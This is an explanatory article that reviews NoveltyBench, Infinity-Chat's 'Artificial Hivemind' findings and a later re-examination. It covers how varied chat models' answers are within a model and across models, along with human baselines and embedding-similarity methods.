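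The two published scores are enough to work out roughly how good the new answers were. Let $W$ be the sum of the utility formula's weights at the positions where new answers appear, averaged over prompts. The average quality of new answers, with earlier ones counting for more, is then

$$\bar{u} = \frac{\text{utility}_{10}}{0.224 \times W}$$

Zhang and colleagues don't report $W$, but distinct-10 gives a range for it. $W$ is largest if all the new answers come first, and smallest if all but the first come at the end. For Llama 3.2 1B, $W$ is between 2.40 and 3.88, so the average quality of the new answers is between 3.2 and 5.2 out of 10. The same calculation gives an average of at least 5.7 for Gemma 2 2B and at least 6.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

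The reward model gave Llama 3.2 1B's new answers clearly lower scores than Gemma 2 2B's, whatever order they came in. Much of the Llama model's variety is probably mistakes and muddled replies, since there are many more ways to answer a question badly than well. Gemma 2 2B is better evidence that a small chat model can give answers that are both varied and good, at least by the reward model's scores.

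Adding quality to the score makes a large difference to Llama 3.2 1B, a very weak model, and smaller differences to the other 19 models. For those 19, the rankings by utility and by variety are close, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Each of the three Gemma models ranks higher on utility than on variety or keeps nearly the same place, while Llama 3.2 3B drops from fourth on variety to eighth on utility.

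Schapiro and colleagues also compared utility with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.32, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower utility. Variety probably falls more than utility as models become more capable, because their better answers usually add some utility.

### One answer or ten

Zhang and colleagues also recalculated utility at different levels of user patience for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, whose sizes are public. With patience at zero, where only the first answer counts, the larger models score higher. As patience rises, utility falls faster for the larger models because more of their extra answers are repeats.

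In Gemma 2, the order has completely reversed by the benchmark's standard patience of 0.8, where the smallest model has the highest utility and the largest has the lowest. The Llama 3 ranking does not follow size. The 8B model leads, followed by the 405B, the 3B, the 70B and the 1B. The 1B and 70B are therefore the weakest choices for someone who wants several good suggestions from a Llama model, and picking a smaller model does not reliably improve variety.

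The curves do support Zhang and colleagues' warning that a benchmark based on single answers can mislead a user who wants several suggestions.

### The comparison with people

NoveltyBench's eight authors each answered the 100 hand-written prompts to provide a human baseline. For each prompt, they compared their eight answers with eight from each of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When the models answered in separate conversations, they gave fewer different answers than the eight people did.

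Zhang and colleagues printed the human answers to four of the prompts. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the eight people named seven different mathematicians, and two people chose Maryam Mirzakhani. GPT-4o named her in four of five replies. The people's names for a dappled-gray filly included Jumpy, Oolong, Teazle and Greg, while all five of GPT-4o's suggestions contained "Silver" or "Luna".

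People were not perfectly random either. Their eight rolls of the imaginary 20-sided die were 17, 18, 9, 20, 7, 20, 19 and 13. Five of these are 17 or higher, and a fair die would give five or more such rolls about 1% of the time. GPT-4o's printed rolls also leaned towards high numbers. On this prompt, the people and the model differed more in how widely their answers spread than in how random they were.

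Zhang and colleagues regard their own answers as a rough lower bound on human variety, because eight people who work or study at the same university are more alike than the public. This argument is reasonable, but their answers could also have been more varied than other people's because they were building a benchmark of variety. Anyone who knows that a test is about unusual answers may avoid the obvious one, even without meaning to. A group of strangers who didn't know the purpose might have named the Toyota Camry more than once.

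Some of the human variety also came from answers that didn't fit the question. One person, asked for the best car to get in 2023, named a 2025 Rivian R1S. Distinct-k counts that as a new answer, just as it does a small model's mistakes.

The printed human answers also differ in style from GPT-4o's. They are mostly a word or two, while GPT-4o explained each suggestion in a sentence or more. NoveltyBench trained its classifier only on pairs of model answers, so bare replies like "Tony" and "Monte" are unlike most of its training data. Nobody has reported how accurate it is on them. This hardly matters for the four printed prompts, because a reader can see that the people's answers differ. The classifier's errors could matter more on the creative prompts, where two poems or stories may partly overlap.

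The comparison is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that even their group of eight colleagues gave more varied answers than most leading models, but they compared the group with only three models. The other 17 have scores only for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, which can't be compared with scores for eight answers to each of 100 prompts. All three are large commercial models, and smaller models such as Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B might have come much closer to the human level. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that three leading chat models of early 2025, asked the same question in separate conversations, gave less varied answers than the eight colleagues did.

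### Four ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues used the same three models and 100 prompts to test whether a user can get more variety by asking differently. They compared four methods, with eight answers each:

- **Resampling:** they sent the same prompt in separate conversations, as in the main benchmark.
- **Paraphrasing:** they worded the prompt differently for each answer.
- **System prompt:** before the user's question, they added a standing instruction that began "You are a producer of unique answers" and told the model to give each user something novel.
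- **In-context regeneration:** they stayed in one conversation and asked for a different answer each time, with all the earlier answers still in view.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt increased variety only slightly. Regeneration increased it far more, and with it all three models gave roughly as much variety as the eight people.

The system prompt has only a weak effect, even though it is a direct request for what the user wants. This may be because the model receives the same instruction in each separate conversation and has no record of its answers in the others. It can switch from its usual answer to a less usual one and still give the same less usual answer every time.

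Unlike resampling, regeneration includes the model's earlier answers in the input. Suppose a model recommends the RAV4 in 90% of fresh conversations. Eight such conversations would produce, on average, fewer than one recommendation for another car. In a single conversation, a model that follows the request for something different has to drop the RAV4 after the first answer. Its later answers then come from the cars that shared the remaining 10%, which resampling rarely produced.

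This comparison gives the models an advantage. Each of the eight people gave one answer to each prompt, so two of them could happen to choose the same mathematician. A model with its previous answers in context can avoid repeating any of them, as could a person asked for eight different cars. The experiment shows that the models can produce as many different answers as the group did, but their answers in separate conversations remain much less varied.

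With regeneration, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the people on utility. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added variety. But if the models' answers were about as varied as the people's, the quality scores must have contributed too, and the models' style may have raised those scores. A reward model trained on people's preferences between chat replies is likely to score a friendly sentence about why Silver Mist suits a gray filly higher than the single word "Greg". The higher utility is therefore weak evidence that the models' suggestions were better.

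Later results suggest that paraphrasing can do more than it did here. *String Seed of Thought* tested it on the same 100 prompts with DeepSeek-R1, and the average number of different answers in eight rose from 4.70 to 5.63. The average rose from 4.14 to 5.86 for product recommendations but fell slightly for random choices, from 6.07 to 5.93. Temperature may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-R1 ran at 0.6, and raising the temperature to 1 instead of paraphrasing brought the average to 5.57, almost as high. Zhang and colleagues were already sampling at 1, so paraphrasing may have had less to add.

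A person who wants a longer list can get one by regenerating the answer, though Zhang and colleagues consider this cumbersome. Regenerating doesn't help people who each ask once and take the first answer.

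## Infinity-Chat: real users' questions and the similarity of the answers

NoveltyBench tests each model separately, whereas Infinity-Chat also compares different models' answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat from queries people sent to ChatGPT, and gave 100 of those queries to 79 models.

### Choosing the questions

Infinity-Chat draws on WildChat, as most of NoveltyBench does. Jiang and colleagues kept the 37,426 queries that were in English, between 15 and 200 characters long, sent to GPT-4 models and not labeled toxic or harmful in WildChat.

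GPT-4o then judged each query in up to three steps. It first decided whether the query was meaningful, which ruled out strings such as "asdjklqwe?". Next it picked out greetings and questions about the model itself. Finally, it decided whether the query had one best answer or several equally valid ones. It also corrected the wording, changing "making work commun better" to "making work communication better", for example, so the queries are lightly edited versions of what people typed.

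This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. The other 2,539 were presumably gibberish, greetings and questions about the model. The closed queries include yes/no questions, questions with a precise answer (the number of atoms in 6.71 grams of sulfur) and tightly specified writing tasks, such as an email thanking Kathy for her quick reply and confirming that her invoice has arrived.

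The open-ended queries vary in how much freedom they allow. "Name one meaning of life" and a request for a joke about electric vehicles allow a lot. A request for one paragraph on the economy of Han dynasty China allows less, because most good answers will mention iron tools and the Silk Road. Another query is a request to paraphrase a sentence about a domain name, a kind of task that NoveltyBench's filter was meant to exclude.

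To check GPT-4o's sorting, Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people online and had three of them judge each of 100 queries, apparently the same 100 that the models answered. A majority called 89 of the queries open-ended, and at least one person did so for every query. The participants also estimated how many reasonable answers each open-ended query allowed:

| Reasonable answers | Share of judgements |
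|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 19% |
| 3 to 10 | 32% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% |
| More than 20 | 35% |

The exact percentages fit a total of 251 judgements out of a possible 300. If the missing 49 came from people who thought the query wasn't open-ended, about a third of all judgements were that the query left little or no room for variety.

### What the users wanted

For the taxonomy, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of 18 categories. They told it to assign every category that applied to a query, briefly justify each choice, and create a new category if none fitted. The final taxonomy has six main categories and 17 subcategories, with creative content and brainstorming counted as both because they have no subdivisions.

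| Category | Share of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% | A short poem about watching a sunset |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for senior citizens |
| Open-ended questions | Analytical 22.6%, speculative 22.2%, abstract 10.0%, philosophical 3.5%, ambiguous everyday 2.6% | How society might evolve if telepathy became possible |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial 2.5%, value-laden 2.3% | Why some people allow the death penalty |
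| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%, communication styles 3.2% | A play script in the style of the comic strip *Dilbert* |
| Information-seeking | Concept explanations 23.6%, skill development 23.5%, problem solving 19.3%, recommendations 11.0%, personal advice 4.1%, decision support 2.2% | A good second-hand laptop for learning Python |

The percentages add up to 264% because a query can have several labels, and the average query has between two and three. The *Dilbert* script, for instance, could count as both creative content and a writing genre.

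The shares are approximate, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74.7% of the time. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, where Jiang is a doctoral student, lists brainstorming among the most common categories, but brainstorming ranks fifth of the six by these shares.

### Fifty answers from each model

Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p sampling. At every step, the software kept only the most likely words that together made up at least 90% of the probability, and drew from those. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, this would remove "that", because the other three words account for 92%. Top-p sampling cuts out rare and often nonsensical words, but it also somewhat reduces variety.

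Jiang and colleagues turned every answer into an embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Fifty answers form 1,225 different pairs. For each model and prompt, within-model repetition is the average cosine similarity over those pairs, where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{1225} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The printed examples give some idea of what the scores mean. Two 30-word essays on global warming scored 0.996, and they are identical except that one has "its devastating effects" and the other has "climate change's devastating effects". For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", pairs of answers that both compared time to a river scored between 0.69 and 0.86. Pairs in which one answer used a river and the other a tapestry scored 0.59 and 0.66.

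A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two answers agree. Two summaries of the Nissan R390, a 1990s racing car, scored 0.855. One describes a rally car with a 2.6-litre six-cylinder engine, and the other a Le Mans racer with a 3.5-litre V8.

Judging whether a score is high or low also requires a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues consider that baseline far too easy to exceed, an objection discussed in the next section.

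### How much each model repeats itself

The main results cover 25 models, which Jiang and colleagues chose for their size or strength within each family. For 79% of the pairs of one model and one prompt, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8.

Across all 79 models in the appendix, the figure is 70%. It ranges from 20% for Qwen2-0.5B, a tiny Alibaba model, to 92% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The 79% figure therefore describes large and leading chat models of 2024 and early 2025, not chat models in general.

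Models varied their answers only slightly more when the prompt allowed more freedom. Jiang and colleagues split the prompts by whether any of the three human judges had estimated that a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for the freer prompts and 0.837 for the others.

Rewording a prompt made little difference either. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, then collected 20 answers to every version from each of the 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Gemma 2 27B compared time to a river for all five wordings of one request. This matters in practice because people who want the same thing rarely type exactly the same words.

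### Model size and base models

The appendix also lets readers compare models of different sizes. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 100, on which each model's average similarity was above 0.9.

| Family | Prompts above 0.9, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B: 0, 1.8B: 12, 4B: 6, 7B: 26, 14B: 37, 32B: 37, 72B: 50, 110B: 48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 1, 1.5B: 3, 3B: 14, 7B: 31, 14B: 34, 32B: 36, 72B: 48 |
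| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 13, 1.7B: 44, 4B: 51, 8B: 56, 14B: 52, 32B: 40 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 19, 9B: 30, 27B: 33 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 19, 70B: 23, 405B: 43 |

Repetition rises with size in most of these families, and the smallest model in every family repeats itself least. The main exception is Qwen3, whose repetition peaks at 8B and then falls. As on NoveltyBench, size is not the only cause. Llama 3.3 70B was above 0.9 on 51 prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, was above it on 23. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o mini was above 0.9 on 53 prompts, more than any of the three releases of the larger GPT-4o, which ranged from 40 to 51. o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was above 0.9 on only 27.

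Jiang and colleagues did not score the quality of these answers, so some of the variety in the smallest models' answers may come from mistakes, as it probably does on NoveltyBench.

The two benchmarks agree well on which models repeat themselves most. Across the 18 models that appear in both, the rank correlation between distinct-10 and the number of prompts above 0.9 is 0.86, whichever release of GPT-4o is used. The five Llama models they share come out in the same order. The benchmarks disagree most on Cohere's Command R and R+, which look much more repetitive on NoveltyBench. Since the two measure sameness differently, a quirk of either method is unlikely to explain the overall ranking. However, both rely heavily on WildChat prompts and could share any bias from them.

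Every model on the list had been through post-training, so Infinity-Chat provides no evidence about base models. Jiang and colleagues still describe tests of base models as future work in the October 2026 revision of their paper. A later study, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), looks for the origin of similar answers in base models.

### How much different models resemble one another

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar two models were by taking the average cosine between their answers to the same prompt. This average ranged from 71% to 82% across pairs of the 25 main models. These percentages are cosines multiplied by 100, so 82% doesn't mean that two models share 82% of their words or ideas.

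The table shows six of the models, with each model's similarity to itself in bold.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-Max | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **88** | 81 | 81 | 77 | 75 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | **86** | 82 | 78 | 76 | 73 |
| Qwen-Max | 81 | 82 | **90** | 77 | 75 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 78 | 77 | **87** | 75 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 76 | 75 | 75 | **89** | 71 |
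| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 71 | **88** |

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max come from three companies in two countries, yet each model's answers are nearly as similar to the other two models' answers as they are to each other. Claude's and Gemini's answers are less similar to those of the other models. For all six models, answers from the same model are still more alike than answers from that model and any other on the list.

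Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. Given a prompt about iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". For a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto is weaker evidence of convergence because both models come from Alibaba and probably share much of their training. The iPhone phrase came from competing companies' models, but it is also a stock advertising phrase.

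The best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 25 models' 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two main clusters, a large one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second cluster, but not that the river metaphor dominates.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much different models' answers overlap. For each prompt, they took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. If each model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models, and on some prompts they came from more than ten.

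The opposite extreme helps to interpret this number. Suppose that all 25 models were interchangeable, so that nothing in an answer gave away which model had written it. Any 50 answers chosen for their content would then be like a random draw from the pool. A given model would be missing from the draw about 12% of the time, so the expected number of models is

$$25 \times \left(1 - \frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right) \approx 22$$

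The count of eight models is well above one, and the most similar answers often come from different companies' models. But eight is also well below 22, so the models remain far from indistinguishable. The count covers only the most similar 4% of answers, where overlap is easiest to find, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

### The case for an "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues use the term "Artificial Hivemind" to describe how each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. The name fits the similarity between models better than the repetition within one, since a hive mind is many individuals thinking as one. Yulia Tsvetkov, a co-author of the paper, told the Allen School that the models converge despite their different designs and training methods. She compared this to groupthink and warned of shared blind spots and correlated errors in fields such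 as medicine and science. If three models tend to make the same mistake, a doctor who consults all three may take their agreement as confirmation.

Jiang and colleagues list overlapping training data, similar post-training, memorisation and contamination as possible reasons why models converge, but leave it to later work to determine which of these are responsible.

The Infinity-Chat paper argues that combining models will add less variety than people expect. Developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. Using only one model to write this text can worsen mode collapse, so some developers combine the output of several. But if those models give similar answers, the new model will still learn from a narrow range of text.

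The similarity figures support this argument more for some combinations of models than for others. GPT-4o's answers have an average similarity of 0.88. If half the answers came from GPT-4o and half from DeepSeek-V3, the average would be 0.84. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the second model, it would be 0.80, which is twice the improvement, because Gemini's answers are less similar to GPT-4o's. Neither average would fall below 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treat as highly similar. Part of the improvement may be superficial, because embeddings can differ when two models present the same idea in a different format or at a different length.

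Jiang and colleagues' largest concern is that repeated exposure to similar answers will make human thought more uniform, because billions of people may come to use these models for writing, study and decisions. They cite studies that found changes in people's writing style and ideas after ChatGPT became popular. They also worry that models will crowd out less dominant cultures, and give "time is a river" as an example of a Western-centred metaphor that could displace others.

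This last step goes beyond what Infinity-Chat measures. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings of models' answers and preferences between them (covered in a later section), but no answers written by people. The Allen School suggests that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different ones, but the study did not test this. The queries are also all in English. Jiang and colleagues expect similar results in other languages because companies around the world use overlapping training data and similar methods, but they have not checked.

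The paper won one of four best paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The selection committee praised the dataset, the taxonomy and the scale of the study, and shared the authors' concern about creativity and independent thinking. Schaeffer and colleagues published their re-examination of the evidence nine months later.

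## Does the Infinity-Chat evidence show that models converge?

The Infinity-Chat evidence shows that chat models often repeat themselves and that, on at least some prompts, different models have the same most common answer. It does not show how much of the measured similarity comes from shared ideas, or whether people's answers would vary more. In their September 2026 re-examination, Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether an Artificial Hivemind exists and argue only that the published evidence does not establish that it does.

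They used two sets of answers. For the first, they asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about each of 12 topics, 50 times per topic. Most of these models are newer than the ones in the original study. They include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though OpenAI's were no newer than GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues privately shared the second set, which contains answers from 43 of their original models. Anyone can download these 43 open-weight models, so the set leaves out GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

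### The time metaphor: one river, not two clusters

The first version of the original paper stated that the 25 models' metaphors for time formed "just two primary clusters", the river and the weaver. This description was based on a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings, which shows only the two directions along which the embeddings vary most.

For time metaphors, the top two directions account for about 35% of the variation among the newer models' answers and 18% among those of the 43 original models. The plot therefore leaves out most of the variation and is a poor basis for counting clusters. There may still be only two, because two groups can differ along one direction while the answers within each group vary along many others.

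Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering programs on fuller versions of the embeddings. A mixture model fits round clouds to the data, using the number of clouds that best balances accuracy against complexity. HDBSCAN identifies dense patches separated by sparse regions. Spectral analysis links each answer to its nearest neighbours and identifies groups with few links between them. The table gives the number of clusters each program found among the time metaphors.

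| Method | 15 newer models | 43 original models | Samples of 15 from the original 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Spectral analysis | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

These counts are weak evidence against two clusters. The programs' counts differ by a factor of ten on the same 43 models, and the sample with as many answers as the new set sometimes yields only one or two clusters. Coarser settings also produce exactly two clusters on the full original set. HDBSCAN does the same with a minimum cluster size of 10 and the original study's embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues list this result among the deliberately coarse settings, but their main analysis used a minimum of 15, and a smaller minimum normally produces more clusters.

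Reading the answers is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, only the text of each answer and had it record everything the answer compared time to.

| | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Answers that use a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common metaphor | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
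| Answers that use weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different metaphors in total | 37 | 144 |
| River's share of answers with only one metaphor | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In a separate run, a language model relabelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the first labels. Its main label matched one of the original labels for all 100 of the newer models' answers and for 96 of the 100 other answers. Both runs could make the same mistake, but a river metaphor is easy to spot, and a few errors would hardly change shares this lopsided.

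Many of the rare metaphors, which include trains, candles and glaciers, come from answers that list several options. Of the newer models' 750 answers, 132 list options, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appear only in those lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed options 86% of the time, while OpenAI's models never did. Among the original models, 66 of the 144 metaphors appear only in the long brainstorming lists of one Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview. A list gives the reader a choice, but a model that offers the same list every time isn't varying its answers.

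To summarise the spread, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of metaphors, where $p_i$ is the share of metaphor $i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective number of metaphors is 2 when two are equally common and 10 when ten are. For the newer models, it is 6.23 if every mention counts, but 1.86 among answers with a single metaphor. The 1.86 comes from one metaphor with 85% of the answers and ten others that divide up the rest, none with more than about 5%, so it doesn't support the description of two clusters.

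According to the labels, the claim of two clusters is wrong, because weaving is only one of many minor alternatives to the river. The answers also look more alike in the labels than in the original description. If the answers had split 80–20 between rivers and weavers, two random answers would share a metaphor 68% of the time. Among the original models' single-metaphor answers, 92% use a river, so two random answers both use it about 85% of the time. The 43 models come from several developers, so much of this agreement is between different companies' models.

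The labels don't cover all the answers in the original plot, because the shared set leaves out some commercial models that were among the plot's 25. The prompts also differed. The newer models received "Write a metaphor about time", the wording in the original paper's main text, but the original models had received "Write a metaphor involving time". When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 13 of the newer models both versions, "involving" produced slightly more variety across the whole set of answers but made little difference within each model.

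### Time is an unusually repetitive topic

Schaeffer and colleagues chose their 12 topics before collecting any answers, so they could not pick topics to suit their argument. Answers about time were among the least varied. The table shows seven of the 12 topics. The first column of figures gives the average embedding similarity within each model's answers, and the second gives it across all 15 models' answers together. For the last column, Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of 100 answers by their core idea.

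| Topic | Similarity within a model | Similarity across all answers | Share of the most common idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.854 | 0.70 | 68% |
| Change | 0.850 | 0.72 | 71.5% |
| The Internet | 0.845 | 0.72 | 62.5% |
| Hope | 0.839 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Travel | 0.772 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Love | 0.769 | 0.62 | 41% |
| Food | 0.741 | 0.57 | 24% |

The answers agree far less on other topics than they do on time. On five of the 12 topics, including hope and food, the most common idea accounted for less than a quarter of the answers. This weakens the time example as evidence of convergence, but not the averages in the original paper, which cover 100 prompts of many kinds.

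The table also shows that embedding similarity only loosely tracks whether answers share an idea. Answers about hope have higher similarity scores than answers about love, both within and across models, but the most common idea about love makes up a much larger share of answers than the most common idea about hope. By the idea labels, models therefore agree more about love, even though embedding similarity ranks hope higher.

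### A fairer baseline for similarity

The original paper used the similarity of answers to different prompts as its baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 for pairs of such answers, and about one pair in 2,000 exceeds 0.8. Compared with that baseline, nearly any two answers to the same prompt look very close.

But a baseline pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen, which share no topic, format or vocabulary. Any competent writer who sticks to the question will produce answers more alike than that, so similarity above the baseline is not evidence of mode collapse.

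Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, using the 43 original models' answers. For 50 prompts, clustering programs grouped the answers' embeddings, and any two answers from different clusters counted as expressing different ideas. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labeled each of 100 answers per prompt with one core idea.

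| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (original paper) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Two answers with different ideas typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 because they answer the same prompt in a similar chat style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, the level the original paper treats as highly similar.

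The labels are probably a better guide than the clusters. The clusters come from the same embeddings that produce the similarity scores, which makes the method partly circular. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first clustering program gave an unusable result, and a second one divided the answers into five clusters regardless of how many ideas there were. If the program splits one idea across two clusters, some pairs counted as different share an idea, and the baseline is too high. But asking for three or eight clusters instead of five barely changed the median, and the labels give nearly the same figure.

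A gap remains even with the fairer baseline. The original paper's pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas. The 61.2% comes from min-p sampling, a method designed to increase variety. The figure was at least as high under the study's ordinary settings.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much agreement lies behind this gap. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that express the same idea, and suppose that all of those pairs exceed 0.8, which keeps the estimate as low as possible. If 20% of the other pairs also exceed 0.8, then

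$$s + 0.20(1-s) = 0.612, \quad \text{so } s \approx 0.52$$

With 32% in place of 20%, $s$ is about 0.43. Roughly half of all pairs would have to share an idea, and more if some of those pairs score below 0.8. This is only an indication, since the percentages come from different sets of models and prompts, but it suggests that the effect is still substantial against the fairer baseline.

The fairer baseline could also hide some convergence. It contains only models' answers, and if chat models share a writing style, their different ideas will look more alike than different people's ideas would. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, since answers to different prompts score 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models. They could not determine whether it adds anything when the topic is the same.

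No single similarity cut-off works for all prompts. In the clustering test, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. It exceeded 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts, so a score of 0.8 on those prompts doesn't suggest a shared idea. But among the metaphors for time, some pairs that both use a river score as low as 0.69, and a cut-off of 0.8 would miss them.

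Embedding similarity still carries some information about ideas. It is higher for a pair labelled as having the same idea than for a pair labelled as having different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What an average of 0.8 can mean

An example with assumed numbers shows how to interpret the original paper's average similarities. Suppose that two answers with the same idea always score 0.85 and two answers with different ideas always score 0.70. If $s$ is again the share of pairs with the same idea, the average similarity is

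$$\bar{s} = 0.85s + 0.70(1-s) = 0.70 + 0.15s$$

| Assumed set of answers | Pairs with the same idea | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All on one idea | 100% | 0.85 |
| 90% on one idea, 10% on another | 82% | 0.823 |
| Ten equally common ideas | 10% | 0.715 |
| Every answer a different idea | 0% | 0.70 |

Ten equally common ideas would be plenty of variety for most users, but the resulting average of 0.715 looks like severe repetition when compared with a baseline of 0.11. The averages for complete repetition and complete variety differ by only 0.15.

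In this example, an average above 0.8 indicates strong concentration, because at least two-thirds of the pairs must share an idea. But that conclusion depends on knowing how different ideas score on the prompt. If different ideas score 0.82, responses spread evenly across ten ideas would also average above 0.8. The original finding that 79% of the combinations of model and prompt exceeded 0.8 therefore mixes cases of real repetition with cases where even different ideas score high.

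A set with one dominant idea and a few exceptions can also have the same average as a set that expresses a single idea in looser wording. If answers with the same idea scored 0.823 instead of 0.85, a set with only one idea would have the same average as the 90–10 set. A user would notice the difference, because only the 90–10 set contains an alternative.

### Newer models repeat themselves about as much

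Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed one of the original measurements. Across their 15 models and 12 topics, the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, and the original report found that this average typically exceeds 0.8. Six of the 12 topics were above 0.8. The match isn't exact because the prompts and models differ from the original ones, but the results show no sign that the problem was fixed in newer models. The test did not include any GPT-5 or later models.

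They don't give an equivalent average for answers from different models, but it follows from their other figures. They measure variety as one minus the average cosine, with each answer's comparison to itself included. This comes to 0.191 within a model and 0.341 across all the answers to a topic. One comparison in fifteen involves a single model, so the average cosine between different models is

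$$1 - \frac{0.341 - 0.191/15}{14/15} \approx 0.65$$

That is lower than the 0.71 to 0.82 that Jiang and colleagues found between their main models. Metaphors may score lower than the more varied Infinity-Chat prompts, so the difference isn't good evidence that newer models have become less similar. For metaphors about time alone, the same calculation gives 0.69, even though four answers in five use a river. Still, the re-examination reproduced the repetition within models but not the level of similarity between them, which the original paper treats as the more serious finding.

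### The missing human answers

People who fear that models will make human expression more uniform assume that the models' answers are less varied than the human answers they replace. Infinity-Chat can't test this assumption because it contains no human answers.

The Allen School's guess that ten people might produce ten different metaphors for time may well overestimate how much people's answers vary. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that favours it may have collapsed onto one answer, or may be reproducing how often people use it. Even identical answers don't show which explanation is right, because people also give the same answer when a prompt has an obvious one, as most English speakers would if asked to complete "as busy as a" ("bee").

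If half of people chose a river, a sample of 100 would be enough for the experiment to distinguish them from models that choose it 80% of the time. It is harder to make sure that people, not language models, write the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts and paid online participants, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The One-Word Census, covered in a later section, instead compares models with established human word norms.

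The number of models behind the 50 most similar answers to a prompt also lacks a suitable baseline. It averaged about eight, where entirely distinct models would give one and interchangeable models would give about 22. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that 22 is only a rough guide, because it assumes the 50 answers were drawn at random, when they were chosen for their similarity. A suitable baseline would be how many of 25 independent and varied writers would appear in such a list, but nobody has measured that.

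The count can also understate agreement. Suppose all 25 models always compare time to a river, but one of them uses the same sentence every time. Its 50 answers would fill the list, so the count would be one, the same as if the models had nothing in common.

### How the original paper changed

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, the month after the re-examination. In the first version, from October 2025, they described two primary clusters and called the random pairs of answers a baseline. In the revision, they refer to two visible regions in a projection and say that their reference is not a matched baseline.

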